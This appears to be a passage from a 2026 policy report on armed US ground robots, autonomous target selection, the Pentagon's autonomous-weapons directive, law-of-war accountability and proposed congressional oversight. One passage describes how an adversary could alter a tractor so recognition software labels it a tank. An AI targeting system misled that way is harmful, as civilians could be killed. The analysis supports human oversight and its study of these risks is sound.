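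Several uses proposed or demonstrated for ground robots do not require a machine to choose a target. In February 2026, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, listed overcoming battlefield obstacles, resupplying troops under attack and evacuating the wounded among his top priorities, according to The Washington Times (2026). By then, an uncrewed Ripsaw M5 had shown it could clear mines autonomously. An Army assessment of an early Ukrainian robot-only assault recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones and giving engineers robots for breaching, Bidochko reports.

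The Army's new Mission Autonomy effort prioritizes combat engineering, logistics and "fires", the Army's word for artillery and similar attacks. Together with the plans for "autonomous strike" mentioned earlier, this suggests ambitions well beyond autonomous driving. The Pentagon also requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, up from a starting budget of $225 million, according to CSIS. An organization with that much money will look for things to automate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and by December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The word "autonomous" in these names does not establish who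 will select targets, and Army leaders have not proposed in their published remarks that a jammed ground robot should do so.

In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the Pentagon's approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If American ground robots come to fire autonomously, they will probably do so first with guns that protect them from drones.

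### Which pressures apply on the ground

The pressure to let a machine act without a link to its operator is greatest when the machine can't stop. A missile or a diving drone has only seconds to act, won't be recovered, and is often aimed at a large object that an operator has already seen. Jamming has already led engineers to give such weapons guidance that works without a signal, and it has apparently helped produce one, the V2U, that picks its own targets.

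Jamming gives an army good reasons to automate a ground robot's driving and its defense against drones. The case for letting the robot select people or crewed vehicles as targets is much weaker, because it can usually wait, retreat or request authorization again, and its targets are mostly people with other people nearby. The exception is a robot guarding soldiers who would be overrun before the link came back. We expect the first serious proposals to involve that situation, although commanders could often control the robot by cable, move the operator closer or use another weapon instead.

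A shortage of operators and degraded radio links may do more than a complete loss of contact to shift target selection from soldiers to software. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and according to CSIS, a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people. An army that wants thousands of robots will want software to do more of the search for targets, even if its radios work perfectly. A degraded link gives the soldier a poor picture, which makes approval more likely to become a formality. Software could then choose the targets in practice without any official having decided that it should.

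## Is human authorization required by law, and who can change the rule?

No American law requires a soldier to approve each shot that an armed robot fires. The law of war binds the people who use the robot, but they can often make the decision to use force well before the robot fires. Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on what it does. The Pentagon's own directive requires more than the law does, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

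| Source of the rule | Who can change it | What it demands when a soldier fires through a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Countries, by treaty or settled practice | The soldier attacks only lawful targets and limits harm to civilians |
| Acts of Congress | Congress and the president | Nothing about the individual shot, but the Pentagon must report waivers and changes of policy |
| The directive | The Pentagon's leaders | The robot's design allows appropriate human judgment, and the soldier operates it with care |

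Commanders can add stricter limits through *rules of engagement*, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. A commander could require a soldier's approval for every shot in one town and drop the requirement a week later, provided the Army had fielded the robot for autonomous use.

### What the law of war demands

A gunner may attack enemy fighters and military objects, but not soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded. The gunner may attack civilians only if they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Even against a lawful target, the gunner must hold fire if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The gunner must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is.

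These duties are the same when the gunner is two kilometers from the gun, but more precautions may be feasible. A tank gunner who waits five seconds for a better look may be killed in that time. A remote gunner who waits usually risks only the robot, so firing at a blurred shape is harder to justify. This argument is weaker when the robot is protecting infantry, because the soldiers beside it may be killed or wounded during the delay.

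The law does not specify when a person must make these judgments. Artillery crews fire at coordinates that someone else supplied, and a soldier who launches a Javelin can't call it back. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) summarizes a similar reading of the directive by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, in which a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

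In some places, though, the law of war could make a soldier's approval necessary in practice. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military target. Suppose a robot's software can't tell a rifleman from a farmer carrying a shovel. A commander who sent it into an inhabited village to pick its own targets would probably break the law. Using the same robot there could be lawful if a soldier examined each target, and using it without the soldier might be lawful in an empty desert where every tank is hostile.

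### Who answers for an unlawful shot

A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official also repeated the misreading that Horowitz complains about, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

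The statement leaves open who is responsible for which mistake. A soldier who recognizes a farmer and fires anyway has committed a crime, whether or not a robot is involved. If the soldier studies the picture carefully and reasonably mistakes a tractor for a tank, the shot is generally not a crime. A soldier who approves 12 cues in a minute without looking falls between these cases and could face a charge such as dereliction of duty. But if a commander gave that soldier four guns to watch during an attack, much of the blame belongs to the commander, and it may be hard to prosecute anyone for a staffing decision.

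If the robot selected the tractor as a target itself, no soldier made that choice. Commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. A robot can't commit a crime, so this doctrine is hard to apply to one. Prosecutors would more likely ask whether the commander was reckless to send the robot there. If the robot had passed its tests and the commander had followed the training, perhaps no individual would be guilty, although the United States would still be responsible as a country. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), thinks Congress is reacting to the fear of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

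In a 2026 monograph, Deveraux finds that Pentagon policy covers how to develop and approve lethal autonomous weapons but leaves a gap on how to use them. Deveraux proposes filling it with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. For a robot unit, rules on authority could specify which officer may let the robot select targets, so investigators would know whose decision to examine first.

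Enforcement also depends on military lawyers. The directive relies on them to review each new weapon, and a commander unsure whether four scattered tanks are still a lawful target would probably ask one. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that Hegseth weakened legal oversight by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and by abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm, but it had not yet established whether these changes increased unlawful harm.

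### What Congress has already enacted

Congress has used its annual defense authorization acts to monitor how the Pentagon applies the directive. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain why it made the change. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires the annual reports described earlier on lethal autonomous weapons. These reports continue through 2029 and must include weapons that received a waiver.

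Section 1061 of the 2026 act adds a faster notice requirement. Within 30 days of waiving senior review, the Pentagon must tell the committees in writing which weapon the waiver covers, why it granted the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

If the Pentagon rushed an autonomous RCV into a war, members of Congress would learn about it, but perhaps only after the robot had been fighting for a month. They could not veto the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues also note that a waiver can outlast the period given in the notice, and suggest requiring an update whenever that happens.

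A robot that is exempt from senior review needs no waiver, so section 1061 requires no notice to the committees. If the Army decided that shooting at tanks counted as defending an uncrewed vehicle, the committees might not learn of it from these notices. A requirement to send them the Army's written record of each exemption would inform them of such decisions.

None of these acts requires a person to approve an attack. The government has written a more definite rule for nuclear weapons. DiNapoli cites a White House policy that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. That policy covered a few decisions by one person, while a rule for armed robots would have to work for thousands of soldiers in very different situations. Still, it shows that officials can write a binding requirement for a human "in the loop"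 when they want one.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The 90-day deadline fell on September 3.

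By early December there was no known public report of a new edition. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, but Just Security still described the update as pending on July 24. No official explanation for a delay is known, though ninety days was a short time for the update. Until a new text appears, the 2023 edition remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon would have to brief Congress on a new edition, but the law does not require it to explain the changes to the public.

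The memorandum gives little detail about what the new edition should contain. Its aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The second aim could support a requirement that a robot fire only within limits its commander has set. It could also mean that a supplier's restrictions should not override a commander's orders.

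Yearly reviews could help the directive keep up with software, but they would make planning harder. The rules could have changed four times between the RCV's 2023 prototype orders and its planned fielding. Frequent revisions would also create more chances to remove a sentence with little notice, as happened to the sentence on lost links in 2023, though also more chances to restore it.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions a week after the order:

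1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI that recommends targets?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
5. Has the Pentagon briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often?
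6. Which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems?

Gallego's concern about manipulation applies to ground robots. An enemy who learned what makes the recognition software label a tractor as a tank could alter a tractor in an allied country and wait for the robot to fire. The United States might lose a base as a result. A soldier who looks carefully before approving the shot is one defense, which is a reason to keep a soldier in the decision even when the software usually performs better.

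Gallego asked for answers by June 26. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, and there has been no known public answer since. A single senator can't force the Pentagon to respond, although a committee has more power to do so.

A supplier's contract can also limit what military software does, which led to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The argument for the Pentagon's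 position is that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools, while the argument for Anthropic's is that a supplier may refuse to provide its product for a use it considers unsafe, even if that use is legal. Such a contract would restrict only one company's software on an armed ground robot, and the Army could look for another supplier.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also shift approval authority. Its organizers want Congress to give it the power to buy equipment, Vincent reports, and they wrote in a memo that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. If the command bought its own robots, its staff, not the Army, might initially decide whether the robots need senior review. Because the staff would be charged with fielding uncrewed weapons quickly, having someone outside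 the command check their exemptions would matter even more.

### What the 2027 defense bills would change

The strongest proposals to put human judgment into law are in the U.S. Senate's defense authorization bill for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which has one section on autonomous weapons policy and another on human oversight of the use of force. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

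The bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The word "employed" matters because the directive's main sentence on human judgment covers only design. Under the Senate text, a unit that gave its gunners no time to look at their targets might violate a statute, even if the robot's design complied.

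To ensure human responsibility, the bill also requires that people have enough data to monitor the weapon and be able to supervise it and to intervene or end its operation. The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and it must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use those records to learn whether a soldier who approved an attack on a tractor had seen a clear or blurred picture.

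The intervention requirement could affect jammed robots the most. If it requires that a soldier be able to intervene at any moment, a robot that has lost its link could not look for new targets, even with senior approval. That would be stricter than the sentence the Pentagon deleted in 2023. If it requires only a stop button that works over a good link, it would change little. Congress could prevent a long dispute over the meaning by adding a sentence about lost communications.

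The bill would not prohibit robots from selecting targets. Liang writes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The bill would write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, would have to check that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Testing a robot against jammers, decoys and hidden tanks takes people and money, so the cut could undo much of what the bill is meant to achieve.

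The House version is shorter. As approved in committee, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Those procedures would be useful for a ground robot with a crew like Wingman's, where the weapon operator could receive targets from a colleague. Naming in advance who authorizes fire would make clear whether the operator was supposed to check the target or simply shoot at it.

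Neither version appears to be law yet. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier to protest the war in Iran, and House leaders had tied their bill to an unrelated measure on voter identification. *Defense, 2027*, a Senate Appropriations Committee budget summary from November, still cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the president had not signed it by then. There was no known report of a signature by early December. The final text could differ a lot from either version.

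Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate bill's provisions, argues that the law is falling behind the technology and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 edition was written to adapt to new technology, and that he worried less about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

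Even a robot that reliably hits the targets its software selects can attack a man who is trying to surrender. Putting the standard into law would stop a future defense secretary from deleting it, but would not make it much clearer, because the Senate bill does not define an appropriate level of judgment.

The main argument against a detailed statute is that it would soon be outdated. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expects any AI policy to be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. They also note that the Senate text does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive review, which leaves it unclear whether a waiver would still be legal. Congress should settle this before a war starts, because the Army would be most likely to request a waiver during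 wartime.

### Competing ideas for the next edition

The administration wants to move quickly. Hegseth's January strategy for military AI says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. Faster senior review would speed approval of a robot that searches a valley for tanks, but not of an RCV whose soldiers select every target, because that robot is already exempt from the review. If the Pentagon wanted to drop one of the two reviews, dropping the first would be safer, because only the second covers how the robot performed in its tests. But a bad design might then get further before anyone senior stopped it.

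Some of the delay may come from the mistaken belief that the directive prohibits fully autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, lists this belief among the myths that officials need to dispel to adopt AI quickly. Wording the directive more plainly could therefore speed up some programs without removing a safeguard.

An article in Just Security recommends tighter definitions, starting with how closely connected the members of a specific target group must be. For ground robots, the new edition could settle the case of the scattered tanks by requiring that the robot either get the soldier's approval again or have already passed senior review as an autonomous weapon. This would slow some attacks but remove the largest uncertainty about robots that pursue a formation.

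CSIS would go further and treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike now matters as much as the drone that delivers the explosive. Under this proposal, one review could cover software that the Army installs on a hundred robots, and officials would review the software again when it changed. Whether the proposal would cover aided target recognition depends on the wording, because the current definitions leave out software that only cues targets. If a new definition included software that proposes targets as well as software that selects them, senior officials would review the kind of robot the Army is most likely to use first.

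Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum time for a person to decide, because an operator without at least a few seconds can end up approving fire automatically. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defenses that have to react at once, such as a robot shooting down drones. Such a rule would be easy to test, unlike the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". But it would conflict with the Army's wish for speed, since a four-second minimum would take up the whole shortened engagement in the earlier ATLAS example.

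A minimum wait before approval doesn't ensure that the soldier is looking, and five seconds is of little use if the picture is frozen. The minimum would also have to apply to each target separately, or a soldier could wait once and then approve a list of five.
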